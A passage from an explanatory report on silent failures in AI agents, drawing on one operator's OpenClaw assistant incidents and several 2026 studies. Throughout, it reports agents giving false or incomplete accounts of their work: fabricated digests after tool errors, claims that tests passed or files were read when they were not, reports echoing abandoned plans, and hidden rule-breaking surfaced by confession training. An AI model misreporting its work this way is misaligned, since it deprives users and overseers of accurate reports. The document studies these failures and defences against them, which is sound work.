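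If that last assumption is false, the masking may disappear. A manager who receives a count of repairs sees it rise from 5 to 10 to 20 before anything fails. She might also notice the repairs themselves, for instance because she keeps turning up to meetings that have moved. The assistant can't hide some faults, such as a missing crane, because it has no way to make up for them. And if the number of faults stays at five a week, no collapse is approaching, though the repairs still hide the causes of the faults, as with the late supplier.

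### When the monitor reports no problem

The table is also based on the assumption that the manager sees every failure the assistant doesn't repair. People who run large computer systems can't count on this. They call a fault a "gray failure" if it makes a system serve its users badly while the monitoring still reports that the system is healthy. For example, monitoring software may check every few seconds whether each server is running. A server with a failing disk can keep passing this check, because responding takes almost no work, while customers wait a minute for a file or get an error message.

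Automatic repairs can make faults harder to find. If a faulty network switch loses some of the data passing through it, the sending computer gets no acknowledgement for that data and sends it again. The file arrives complete but late, so a check that only tests whether files arrive will pass. Resending the data also adds traffic, which can make the delays worse at busy times.

While the 747's autopilot was compensating, nobody on board was worse off. In a gray failure, somebody is already worse off, but the monitoring doesn't measure what that person experiences. At the building firm, this might be the supplier's clerk, who now gets six reminders a week, or an electrician who drove to a meeting that the assistant had moved an hour earlier. The manager's project overview could still show every task as done, so she would learn more by calling the clerk than by checking the overview again.

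## How did failures disappear inside one running personal assistant?

The next example is real, unlike the clerk and the electrician. It involves a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026, built and operated by the person who uses it. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, including an evening digest, a weekly review and a nightly search for themes in the user's notes. Over eight weeks, the user documented in detail 22 failures that the assistant's monitoring missed and that no one noticed at first.

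### Thousands of checks and 22 incidents

The operator built the assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw came out in November 2025. By August 2026 it had more than 370,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

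This assistant had far more checks than most people would set up, with 4,286 automated tests of individual pieces of code and another 827 checks that the whole system was still following its own rules. The operator has published the software that runs the rule checks as *openclaw-ontology-engine*, a package other developers can install.

The record includes only failures that went unnoticed for a while, while monitoring showed no problem, and whose causes the operator had fully analyzed. Each analysis traced the chain of causes before anyone changed the code. Some incidents contained several separate failures, and the operator counted at least 28 silent failures in total.

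The operator first sorted the incidents by which job had failed, but the same mechanisms recurred in unrelated jobs. The operator then sorted them by how the error had escaped notice, which produced five classes. The last nine incidents fit these classes without any changes to them.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code is right, but the computer behaves differently from the test computer | 1 | A monitoring script died and stayed dead for seven days |
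| The code relies on a wrong assumption about its surroundings | 4 | A filter couldn't find a file it needed and let everything through for five days |
| A program loses the error message or strips out its cause | 5 | An alert gave no clue to why the evening digest had failed |
| A language model turns faulty input into a confident false statement | 4 | A digest described a crisis that never happened |
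| Someone skips an operating step, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed | 8 | The user got no replies for 13 hours |

The simplest case is the monitoring script that stopped running. The operator tested the assistant on Linux but ran it on a Mac, where a standard text-processing tool stops when it reads malformed text. When the tool stopped, so did the script that was supposed to detect failures. Nothing monitored the script itself, so nobody noticed for a week.

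The filter needed a file that listed the system's components, and its code looked for the file in three places. On the machine where the assistant ran, the file was somewhere else, so the program switched to an unfiltered mode and recorded this in a log that nobody read. All the tests passed because whoever set them up had put the file in one of the places the code checked.

### The Hugging Face crisis

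The nightly job goes through about 290 notes in two stages. First, a language model extracts whatever looks significant. Then a model combines the extracts into a short report, and the assistant sends it to the user.

One night, some text copied from the web contained a malformed character, with these results:

1. The software was writing a request to the language model when it reached the character. It stopped there and sent an incomplete request.
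2. The receiving program rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", which means that the request wasn't in a valid format.
3. The first stage wrote this message to the same output channel as its results.
4. The job saved everything in that channel as the night's extracts.
5. The second stage gave a model a collection of error messages and an instruction to find themes in them.

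The model built a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" around error codes. Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, so trouble there could plausibly explain the codes. The user received the analysis as a routine digest.

This went further than a gray failure, because the user also received a false account of the world, in the usual format and at the usual time. The operator calls this "fail-plausible" and considers it the most dangerous of the five classes. The most important repair was a three-character change that sent error messages to a separate channel, so they could no longer be mistaken for extracts.

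Later experiments suggest that how a tool reports an error strongly affects whether a model answers honestly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), one model never gave a dishonest answer when a tool labelled its reply as an error, but did so up to 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and returned unusable content. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found that between 6% and 26% of runs with deliberately planted faults ended in a confident fabrication, depending on the model. The nightly job fits this pattern, since the text contained the word "error" but arrived where the extracts belonged.

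### An alert with no cause in it

The evening digest failed two days in a row, and each time the operator received an alert that read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". This standard message means only that one program got an invalid response from another.

The assistant could use language models from eight providers. After repeated failures at its main provider, the software had stopped sending requests there and switched to a backup. But the daytime jobs had already used up the backup's free allowance, so it rejected the evening's request with a reply that gave the reason.

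Three programs then handled the reply before it became an alert. The first wrapped the provider's explanation inside a general 502 error. The second read the error's heading but not the explanation inside. The third kept only the error number and its standard phrase. Programs routinely simplify errors for the next program in line, but together these steps removed the information the operator needed. If the operator had known that the free allowance had run out, the remedy would have been obvious, such as paying for more or moving some of the daytime jobs to another provider.

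Calling this failure silent stretches the word, because an alert did arrive. The operator included it because nobody could act on the alert, and concedes that other people might classify two or three of the incidents differently.

### Thirteen hours without a reply

OpenClaw has a feature called the heartbeat, which runs its agent at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a page from when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, gives the purpose as raising such matters "without spamming the user". If there is nothing to raise, the agent replies with the code HEARTBEAT_OK. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the software then strips out the code and drops the reply, so the user sees nothing.

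A file called HEARTBEAT.md controls these checks. According to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, users leave the file empty to skip the checks or list what the agent should look at.

After dealing with an alert, the operator's agent wrote "task complete" notes into this file, as if it were an ordinary notepad. Because the file was no longer empty, the software began instructing the model to reply with the code HEARTBEAT_OK whenever nothing needed attention. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every message from the user with that code. The program that delivers the replies removed the code each time, which left nothing to deliver.

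Every part of the system worked as its designers intended, but they had chosen silence as the signal that all was well. With an assistant like this, or one of OpenAI's Dots, a quiet morning may mean that nothing has happened or that the assistant can't send a message. A user who had no reason to write to the assistant during those 13 hours would have noticed nothing unusual.

### What starts a failure and what hides it

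The operator found three layers of causes in nearly every incident: a trigger that starts the trouble, a design flaw (the amplifier) that spreads it, and a concealer that hides it from people. The table applies this scheme to the three incidents. The operator names the trigger and amplifier of the invented crisis, and the other entries are inferences from the accounts of what happened.

| Incident | Trigger | Amplifier | Concealer |
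|---|---|---|---|
| Invented crisis | A malformed character | Errors and results shared an output channel | The model turned the errors into a plausible report |
| Unexplained alert | The main provider failed | The digest and the daytime jobs shared a free allowance | Three programs removed the explanation |
| Missing replies | The agent wrote notes in a control file | The file affected the answer to every message | The software deleted the code before delivery |

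The scheme helps the operator choose what to repair. Removing the malformed character would have been a first-order fix, like the nurse's trip to fetch linen. It would have saved that night's digest, but web pages will always contain more malformed characters. There are far fewer amplifiers and concealers than possible triggers, and they are part of the system, so its operator can change them.

One mistake recurred after a repair that dealt only with its trigger. A program failed because it lacked a necessary line of code, and the operator added the line. Two days later, an automated tool added a new validation step to eight other programs but left out the same line in each, so the step crashed in all eight. Each program had a guard that let it continue after such a crash, so the jobs ran without the validation and every test passed. The operator reports that every repeated failure in the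 record followed this kind of repair.

### How long the failures lasted and who found them

The operator reports silences lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, although the record also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. One failed because a filter held back messages during quiet hours, including those on the emergency channel.

The 60-day failure affected backups to an external disk. The Mac's privacy protection was blocking scheduled jobs from using the disk, but the error message showed only that the operation wasn't permitted. Over several weeks, the operator tested and rejected six explanations, including a faulty connection and the wrong disk format. The investigation went badly partly because the same protection blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty lists that the system recorded as normal. The answer finally came from the Mac's log.

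None of these failures involved complicated code. The operator found that tests or the next run usually exposed simple programming errors quickly. Failures lasted longest in places that no test covered, such as the Mac's permissions or the connection between two programs that each worked properly. Finding a silent failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as fixing it.

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures. The clues were often slight, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that hadn't arrived the day before. The operator eventually set aside half an hour a week to read the output.

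The automated tests found almost none, but the comparison is biased against them because a fault that a test catches straight away never becomes a silent incident and so isn't in the record. Still, the figures show that a very large set of tests could pass while a person with no special tools could see that something was wrong.

The operator also tried having a language model criticise the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including an invented claim. But it also reported that a text had been cut short when it had been given only a sample of that text. Its own software also contained a wrong file path. The model was therefore subject to the same kinds of failure it was supposed to find.

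Partway through the study, the operator reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the daily audit, which runs the 827 rule checks, could have caught them beforehand. The audit as it then stood would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem. The operator added new checks after each incident and judged that these would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

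The audit itself had faults. Its summary counted checks that failed but left out checks that crashed, so it could report that every rule held when some checks had never finished. Another 67 checks passed for months without testing anything, because their instructions were in a part of the file that the program didn't read. The operator discovered this only when they broke a rule on purpose to test a new check and the check still passed.

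### How much one assistant can show

These figures come from one assistant on one Mac, so the percentages may not apply to others. The 70% figure in particular may depend on an unusually attentive reader. Most people probably don't spend half an hour a week checking their assistant's messages for signs of trouble, and more of the failures might have continued with a less careful reader.

The operator and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the incidents into classes without independent coders. Claude also helped develop the assistant, analyse the incidents and write the manuscript, so a mistaken explanation could have passed through all these stages. The published package shows that the checking software exists, but it comes from the same operator and can't confirm the account of what went wrong. The operator's summary also gives silences of hours to days for the class that includes the invented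 crisis, but one incident in that class lasted for weeks.

The most important gap in the record is probably that it contains only failures that somebody eventually found and analysed. Any failure that was still silent when the study ended is missing, so the longest silent failure may have lasted well over 60 days. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether the 22 incidents were most of the assistant's silent failures or a small part of them.

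Some evidence suggests that other assistants fail in similar ways. The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again*, describes another OpenClaw installation. Every three hours, a script checks for new briefing documents to email, and a small language model reports the result. One day in July, the script's output was "No new briefs to send", but the model reported that it had completed a comprehensive brief. The document was real, but the assistant had written and emailed it weeks earlier. The run history contained dozens of similar false reports going back to June.

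DeLong noticed the problem by reading the messages, which is how the first operator usually noticed problems too. A second AI model diagnosed it, though DeLong wasn't completely certain that this model was reporting the facts correctly either. The second model recommended taking the language model out of the reporting step and forwarding the script's own message instead.

Other users reported similar problems. Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and closely read a sample of 240 excerpts. Some users said that when one model failed, a backup answered without any error to reveal the failure. One complained that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", meaning a placeholder instead of working code. Because a finished run might have produced nothing, users went back to checking the work themselves. These are users' own accounts, and they can't establish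 how often such failures happen.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of agent systems, or about one for every six runs. The study concerns security, where an agent's code can pass its tests and still lack a protection it needs, so the rate may be very different for an assistant that prepares digests or moves meetings.

### Fallbacks that worked and successes that weren't real

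The invented crisis is a clear case of false success. The job had failed to extract anything from the notes, but the user received a finished analysis. The weekly review was another. When its language model failed, a simple backup program filled the review with leftover headings, and the status file recorded that the model had done the work. The result looked plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks. The audit that reported that all its rules held was also a false success, although it involved no language model.

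A few incidents are closer to an unreported repair. The assistant kept producing output for five days when a filter couldn't find its file, and the guards kept eight jobs running after their validation step crashed. Both times the user still got results and the cause remained. But neither repair was as good as the nurse's fix with the clean linen, because the output had lost a filter or a safety check.

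The switch to the backup provider comes closest. While the allowance lasted, the backup presumably gave the jobs what they needed, with no visible sign that the main provider had failed. The allowance was the system's margin, and the operator didn't learn that it had run out until the digest failed.

The 13 hours without replies and the blocked backups were a plainer kind of silent failure, in which the message or the backup never arrived. They differed from unreported repairs and false successes because nothing had repaired the fault and the assistant hadn't told the user that the work was done.

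The record contains so few successful repairs partly because the operator found the incidents by reading the output. A reader can notice a shallow or missing digest, but not a repair that works completely. If the free allowance had been twice as large, the digest might have arrived on both evenings, and the operator would have had no reason to ask which provider had supplied it.

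## Why do agents carry on instead of reporting a fault?

There are at least four possible reasons why an agent might carry on after a fault without reporting it. Its training may have rewarded finishing the work more than stopping honestly. Its instructions may not allow the answer "cannot be determined". A tool may return wrong data without an error, so the agent has no sign of a fault to report. Or the software around the model may be designed to retry or switch to a backup. Experiments support the explanations about tools and instructions fairly well. The evidence on training is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

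### How often are errors silent?

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 bug reports from four popular agent projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI. In 108 of them (42%), the agent seemed to run normally but got something wrong without any warning. Crashes were the second most common problem, with 71 reports.

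The researchers started with 32,373 entries in the projects' public issue trackers. They kept only bugs that people had actively discussed and that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way. The 42% is a share of these bug reports, so it doesn't show how often an agent's runs go wrong. It also leaves out silent errors that no user noticed, so the true share of silent errors may well be higher.

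*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* found about one silent failure for every six runs. The researchers inspected the agents' code themselves, so they didn't depend on users to notice problems. But the rate doesn't apply to agents in general, because they tested only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security tasks chosen partly to find kinds of failure that earlier rounds had missed.

The study is more useful for showing how a flaw gets past a check. Some of the systems divided the work among several AI roles. In one task, the planner forgot to restrict which files a user could open, and the programmer followed the plan. The reviewer checked that the code worked and approved it. None of the three hid the problem, because none had noticed it.

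### When a tool returns the wrong data

Agents get much of their data through APIs, which let one program request data from another. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with small mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research APIs. Eleven mishandled at least one kind of mistake without returning an error. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

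To see what agents do with such data, the researchers built a catalogue of 400 invented records and had agents count the records that met two or three conditions. They introduced one of six faults into the catalogue's server. One fault made it ignore the last condition, another capped every count at five, and a third treated "and" as "or". The server still returned HTTP 200, the standard code for success. Retrying didn't help because the fault repeated on every request. The catalogue returned only the count, so agents couldn't check the records themselves.

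Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs on average. Nothing in the reply marked the number as wrong, so the models had little reason to doubt it.

Extra requests can reveal such a fault. The researchers' remedy, a program called SilentGuard, relies on a simple rule about counts. The records that meet conditions A and B, plus those that meet A but not B, must add up to all the records that meet A:

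N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose 250 samples passed quality control, 90 of them from tumours, and an agent needs the number of tumour samples that passed. The catalogue it uses is faulty and ignores any filter on sample type.

| Request | Working catalogue | Faulty catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, tumour | 90 | 250 |
| Passed, not tumour | 160 | 250 |
| Sum of the two | 250 | 500 |
| Passed, any type | 250 | 250 |

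The faulty catalogue's answer of 250 looks reasonable on its own, but the sum of 500 is impossible when only 250 samples passed. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition and resends the agent's request if a count fails. If the new count also fails, SilentGuard withholds the number from the agent.

This cut wrong answers to 1.7% and left accuracy unchanged when there was no fault. But when there was a fault, the agents usually answered that the count couldn't be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The rule also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. When the researchers later wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the software without a model, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

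### When the instructions leave no room to stop

Ignorance doesn't fully explain why agents carry on, because some notice a fault and answer anyway. Dip and colleagues had the software warn the agent that a count had failed the check, without hiding the count. The agents still gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of runs. With an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence dropped sharply, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

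The researchers then added a short prompt that allowed the agent to say that the count "cannot be determined". The share of wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. The prompt also told agents not to trust tools blindly, so permission to stop may not explain the whole drop. When agents received the same prompt but no warning about the particular count, 73.3% of answers were wrong. The agents needed both a reason to doubt the number and an acceptable alternative to giving it.

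Even then, the result depended heavily on the model. Among the seven open models, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%. Of three newer OpenAI models given the warning and the permission, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 2.3% of runs, but GPT-5.6 Luna was still wrong in 45.1%. The combination also lowered the three models' average accuracy on tasks without a fault, from 92.1% to 78.7%.

Standard instructions seldom seem to give agents the option of reporting a fault. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts supplied with nine widely used agent frameworks, and none told the model what to do when a tool fails. In their tests, mostly on one model, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87% when they instructed the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. With an instruction only to check the tool's result, 6.54% of answers were dishonest.

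Instructions can affect whether an agent reports even a visible failure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks where a tool visibly failed, and 22.8% of their responses claimed success. For the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% on tasks where the user forced a choice and close to zero on neutral tasks. The tasks themselves differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

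A general instruction to be open about limits cut the rate of false success to 9.3%. Requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) cut it to 0.8%, and more of the responses were useful. But every tool in these tasks had failed, so the study can't show whether requiring these fields would also make agents report trouble when there is none.

The building firm manager's instruction to "keep the project moving" also gives her assistant no acceptable way to stop. A required line on the form saying whether the supplier had confirmed would probably prevent some false "on track" messages. But it wouldn't reveal an unreported repair, so the form would also need a line for workarounds.

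### When the software carries on by design

The harness, the program that runs a model's tool calls and passes back the results, can determine what happens to a fault before the model can respond. Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of model behaviour led to different outcomes in different projects. When a model gave a tool a value in an unexpected form, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, Gemini-CLI retried in a loop in 13 of 29, and CrewAI displayed an error message in 5 of 7.

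A harness can also lose information without alerting anyone. In one report, Codex automatically shortened a long conversation to a summary that left out the files the agent had already edited. The agent started again with a new plan. In another, the model behind Gemini-CLI returned an empty response, and the program dropped the user's latest message and continued. Its developers later added automatic retries, with an error message if they all failed. If a retry works, the user may never learn about the earlier failure.

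Retries can still be useful. Dip and colleagues sent every request twice and kept only the second reply. This raised the share of completed tasks from 39.9% to 60.4% when a fault affected only the first call to a tool, though these successful repairs went unreported. It barely helped when the fault lasted. The retries also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, which could be worse than the original fault.

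The researchers also tested a harness that repaired wrong counts by recalculating them another way. On the faults it was designed for, it gave the right count in 57.3% of runs and a wrong one in 3.0%. On the six new kinds of fault, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 of them as verified repairs. The same mechanism can therefore produce a sound repair on one task and a false success on the next, and a user cannot tell them apart.

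People often disagree about whether to fix the harness or the model. In two-thirds of the reports that Chen and colleagues studied, users blamed the harness or proposed a change to it. One user, whose edits Codex had overwritten, suggested having the harness check a file's version before changing it. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

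### Does training teach agents to hide failures?

People who rate a model's code may give a lower rating to a program that crashes than to one that keeps running and returns a poor result. If training rewards high ratings, models may learn to write programs that hide their failures. Parris (2026) proposes this explanation in *AIRA* and calls it the reward-shaped failure hypothesis.

Parris compares two versions of a program that saves data and reports whether the save worked. In the version he considers typical of AI, the program responds to a failed save by writing a warning in a log and returning "ok", the same status it returns after a successful save. In the version he considers typical of people, a failed save raises an error, which notifies whatever called the program that the data is missing.

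Parris used an automatic scanner to look for such patterns in 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. The AI files had 1.8 times as many severe findings per file (0.435 against 0.242), and they had more in all three languages tested. The difference was clearest in error handling, with 263 findings in the AI files against 185 in the human files. The human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, with 96 findings against 80, so the scanner didn't rate AI code as worse in every category.

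The comparison can't show that training is the cause, because Parris didn't vary the training. The two sets of files came from different projects and may have served different purposes. A quick web tool may sensibly be designed to keep running after an error, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Users may also have told the AI to avoid crashes. And models learn from human code, which contains the same patterns, so they could have picked them up before anyone rated their work.

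The scanner assigns severity by fixed rules that don't account for cases where carrying on after an error is the right choice. In a smaller pilot with 300 files on each side, the difference was a factor of only 1.3, and in Python there was practically none. Parris acknowledges that an experiment comparing models before and after training on human ratings is still missing.

The findings also concern the programs that models write, and an agent might write a program that carries on after a fault yet report its own failures honestly. But if AI writes the software that runs other agents, programs like this could hide failures from users. In the personal assistant, the guards that kept eight jobs running without validation worked in much the same way as Parris's example.

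Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested the effect of training more directly. They took a small model that already admitted many of its failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

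The models admitted 68% of failures before the training and an average of 63% afterwards, and in half the runs the rate went up. When the researchers changed only how the computer divided up its calculations, the rate still ranged from 19% to 85%. Rewarding success alone didn't reliably teach these models to hide failures, and how often they admitted them depended largely on chance.

A pilot found some support for the idea that training penalizes honesty. The training gives each response a single score, so an admission at the end of a failed attempt is penalized along with the attempt. When the researchers exempted the admission from that penalty, disclosure rose by 19 percentage points on average. But the pilot had only three pairs of runs, and large differences between runs remained even when failed attempts weren't penalized at all. The main experiments also used small models and puzzles,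 so agents that handle email may behave differently.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), however, found that after similar training, every model tested refused unanswerable questions much less often. Refusing to answer is related to admitting that an attempt failed, but it isn't the same, and the models in Feng's main experiments had first learned to make such admissions. Both studies suggest that leaving honesty out of the reward is risky.

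### Rewarding an honest stop

Rewarding models for declining when they should is an obvious remedy that is easy to get wrong. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* describes a reward for correctly answering answerable questions and refusing unanswerable ones. When *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested simple changes to the training of search agents, such as adding unanswerable questions, one agent refused 52.2% of the time, while others remained overconfident.

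*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that had already received such training. One model's answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%, largely because it declined questions that other models could answer. When it answered, it was about as accurate as before. An assistant like this would report many problems it could have solved.

Feng and colleagues tried to preserve honesty without rewarding it directly, by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. This roughly halved the variation in how often the small model admitted failure, though the model also solved fewer puzzles. In a larger model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, with no loss of performance.

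OpenAI has tried rewarding a model's report separately from its work. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there counts against it. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward for the original answer.

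According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model broke a rule and then hid it in only 4.4% of stress-test cases. Its confessions became more accurate during training even as its main answers got better at fooling a weak judge. Confessions expose misconduct but don't prevent it, so someone still has to read them and act.

Confessions may also miss unreported repairs, because they focus on whether the model broke its instructions. The building firm's assistant broke none when it sent two reminders and moved the meeting, so it could confess honestly without mentioning the reminders or the move. If the manager had told it to report every workaround, leaving one out would have broken an instruction, and a confession could then have revealed it.

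## How much of an agent's work appears in its own report?

Unless the building firm's manager reads her assistant's logs, she knows only what the assistant tells her. An agent leaves two records of its work. The trace is the sequence of actions that the surrounding software logs automatically, and the work report is the agent's own account, usually its last message to the user. Comparing them shows what the agent left out of its report and what it reported incorrectly. Researchers have made this comparison mainly for coding agents, because some programmers publish recordings of their sessions that contain both records.

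### Four claims for 59 actions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' actions with their reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the median report made four claims.

Their main measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

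omission = 1 − (actions the report refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Suppose the building firm's assistant takes ten actions one week and then writes to the manager, "I moved the planning meeting to Thursday and told the client that everything is on track."

| Actions in the log | Number | Covered by the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reading emails and calendar entries | 6 | 0 |
| Sending the supplier reminders | 2 | 0 |
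| Moving the meeting | 1 | 1 |
| Writing to the client | 1 | 1 |

The report refers to two of ten actions, so omission is 0.8. In SWE-chat, omission averaged 0.906, so reports referred to about one action in eleven.

A second measure, recoverability, shows how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action it implied. They then scored the list against the real log with F1, which combines precision (how much of the list is right) and recall (how much of the log the list covers):

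F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A reader of the assistant's message could infer one calendar change and one email. Both inferences are correct, so precision is 1, but they cover only two of the ten actions, so recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. The average in SWE-chat was 0.202.

The omission figure is less alarming than it looks because it mostly reflects how short reports are. Each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all twelve files" counts as covering one update. A report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 0.93, however good it is, and a report that covered every action would be as long as the log.

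Thin reports are normal, even when the work goes well. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a manager can't treat a short report as a sign of trouble.

### Reports that drift back to the plan

Agents often write a plan and then depart from it. On average, the agents in SWE-chat left 28% of their planned steps undone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether the final report was closer to the plan or to what the agent had done.

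For example, an agent plans to read the settings, edit a file and run the tests. It reads the settings and edits the file twice, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps appear in the plan in that order, a share of 1, but only the edit appears in the log, a share of 0.5. The plan share minus the log share is 0.5. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan, and a negative result means it is closer to the log.

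Reports did not generally resemble the agent's plan more than its work, and the median difference across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero. But reports leaned more towards the plan as agents departed further from it, with a correlation of about 0.55. In the sessions with the largest departures, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work.

Part of this pattern follows from how the number is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, and the number can't be positive. In the other sessions, the calculation doesn't force the number above zero, so the drift is probably real, but the correlation overstates it. The study also can't show whether the drift comes from training or from using the plan as an outline for the summary.

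If the drift is real, it makes repairs less likely to be reported. A workaround departs from the plan, so a report that follows the plan is likely to leave it out. The reminders at the building firm, for example, were never part of the plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but the measure failed validation. They used a language model to classify each claim as supported or unsupported by the log, and a human coder judged 99 of the same claims. The model rated 66 as supported and the coder only 36. The two agreed on 55 of the 99, which is not much better than chance. The model rated 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but the researchers drew no conclusion from that figure because of the low agreement.

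Some of the hand-checked claims were wrong. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project, but its log contained no command that would have created one.

### A third of reports contained a false or unsupported claim

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked claims by hand on a larger scale in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the agent's records or went beyond what those records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. One researcher compared each report with the session before it, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports sampled from SWE-chat, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

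Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. The rest misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong place or gave a faulty technical explanation. These proportions may not hold for unchallenged claims, since a user is more likely to notice that a feature doesn't work than that an agent has miscounted some files.

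In one case, a user asked an agent to fix a program that kept failing because its database was missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent looked again and found that its code split the table-creation instructions into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment, which all of them did.

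This was a false success, although the agent had changed the code. Evidence of real work can make a false report more convincing. In one similar case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project.

After a user challenged a claim, correcting it took an average of 12.71 minutes of the agent's time and 4.3 more messages from the user. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, and any time they lost before they noticed the problem.

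Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the trace. In a test on 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They scored the results against their own annotations, so any mistakes the annotators and the detector shared would not show up in these figures.

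A detector like this could have caught the building firm's false "on track" message if the trace showed that no confirmation had arrived. It would miss an unreported repair because it checks only the claims a report contains, and the claim "I moved the planning meeting to Thursday" is true. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favour omission, since the easiest way to avoid them is to claim less.

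### Reviews that stopped early

Developers' own sessions vary too much to show how often agents hide unfinished work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks where they could measure exactly how much of the work each agent had done. The five tasks included checking a billing service for security risks and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each involved between 100 and 519 files, few enough to fit in every commercial model's context window. The researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents, and they asked each agent to describe what its review had covered.

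Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file, even through a search. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see what the reviews missed.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
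| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed to have read everything | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In 80.4% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent misled the reader by either falsely claiming to have read everything or not mentioning the gap. This amounts to 55% of all runs.

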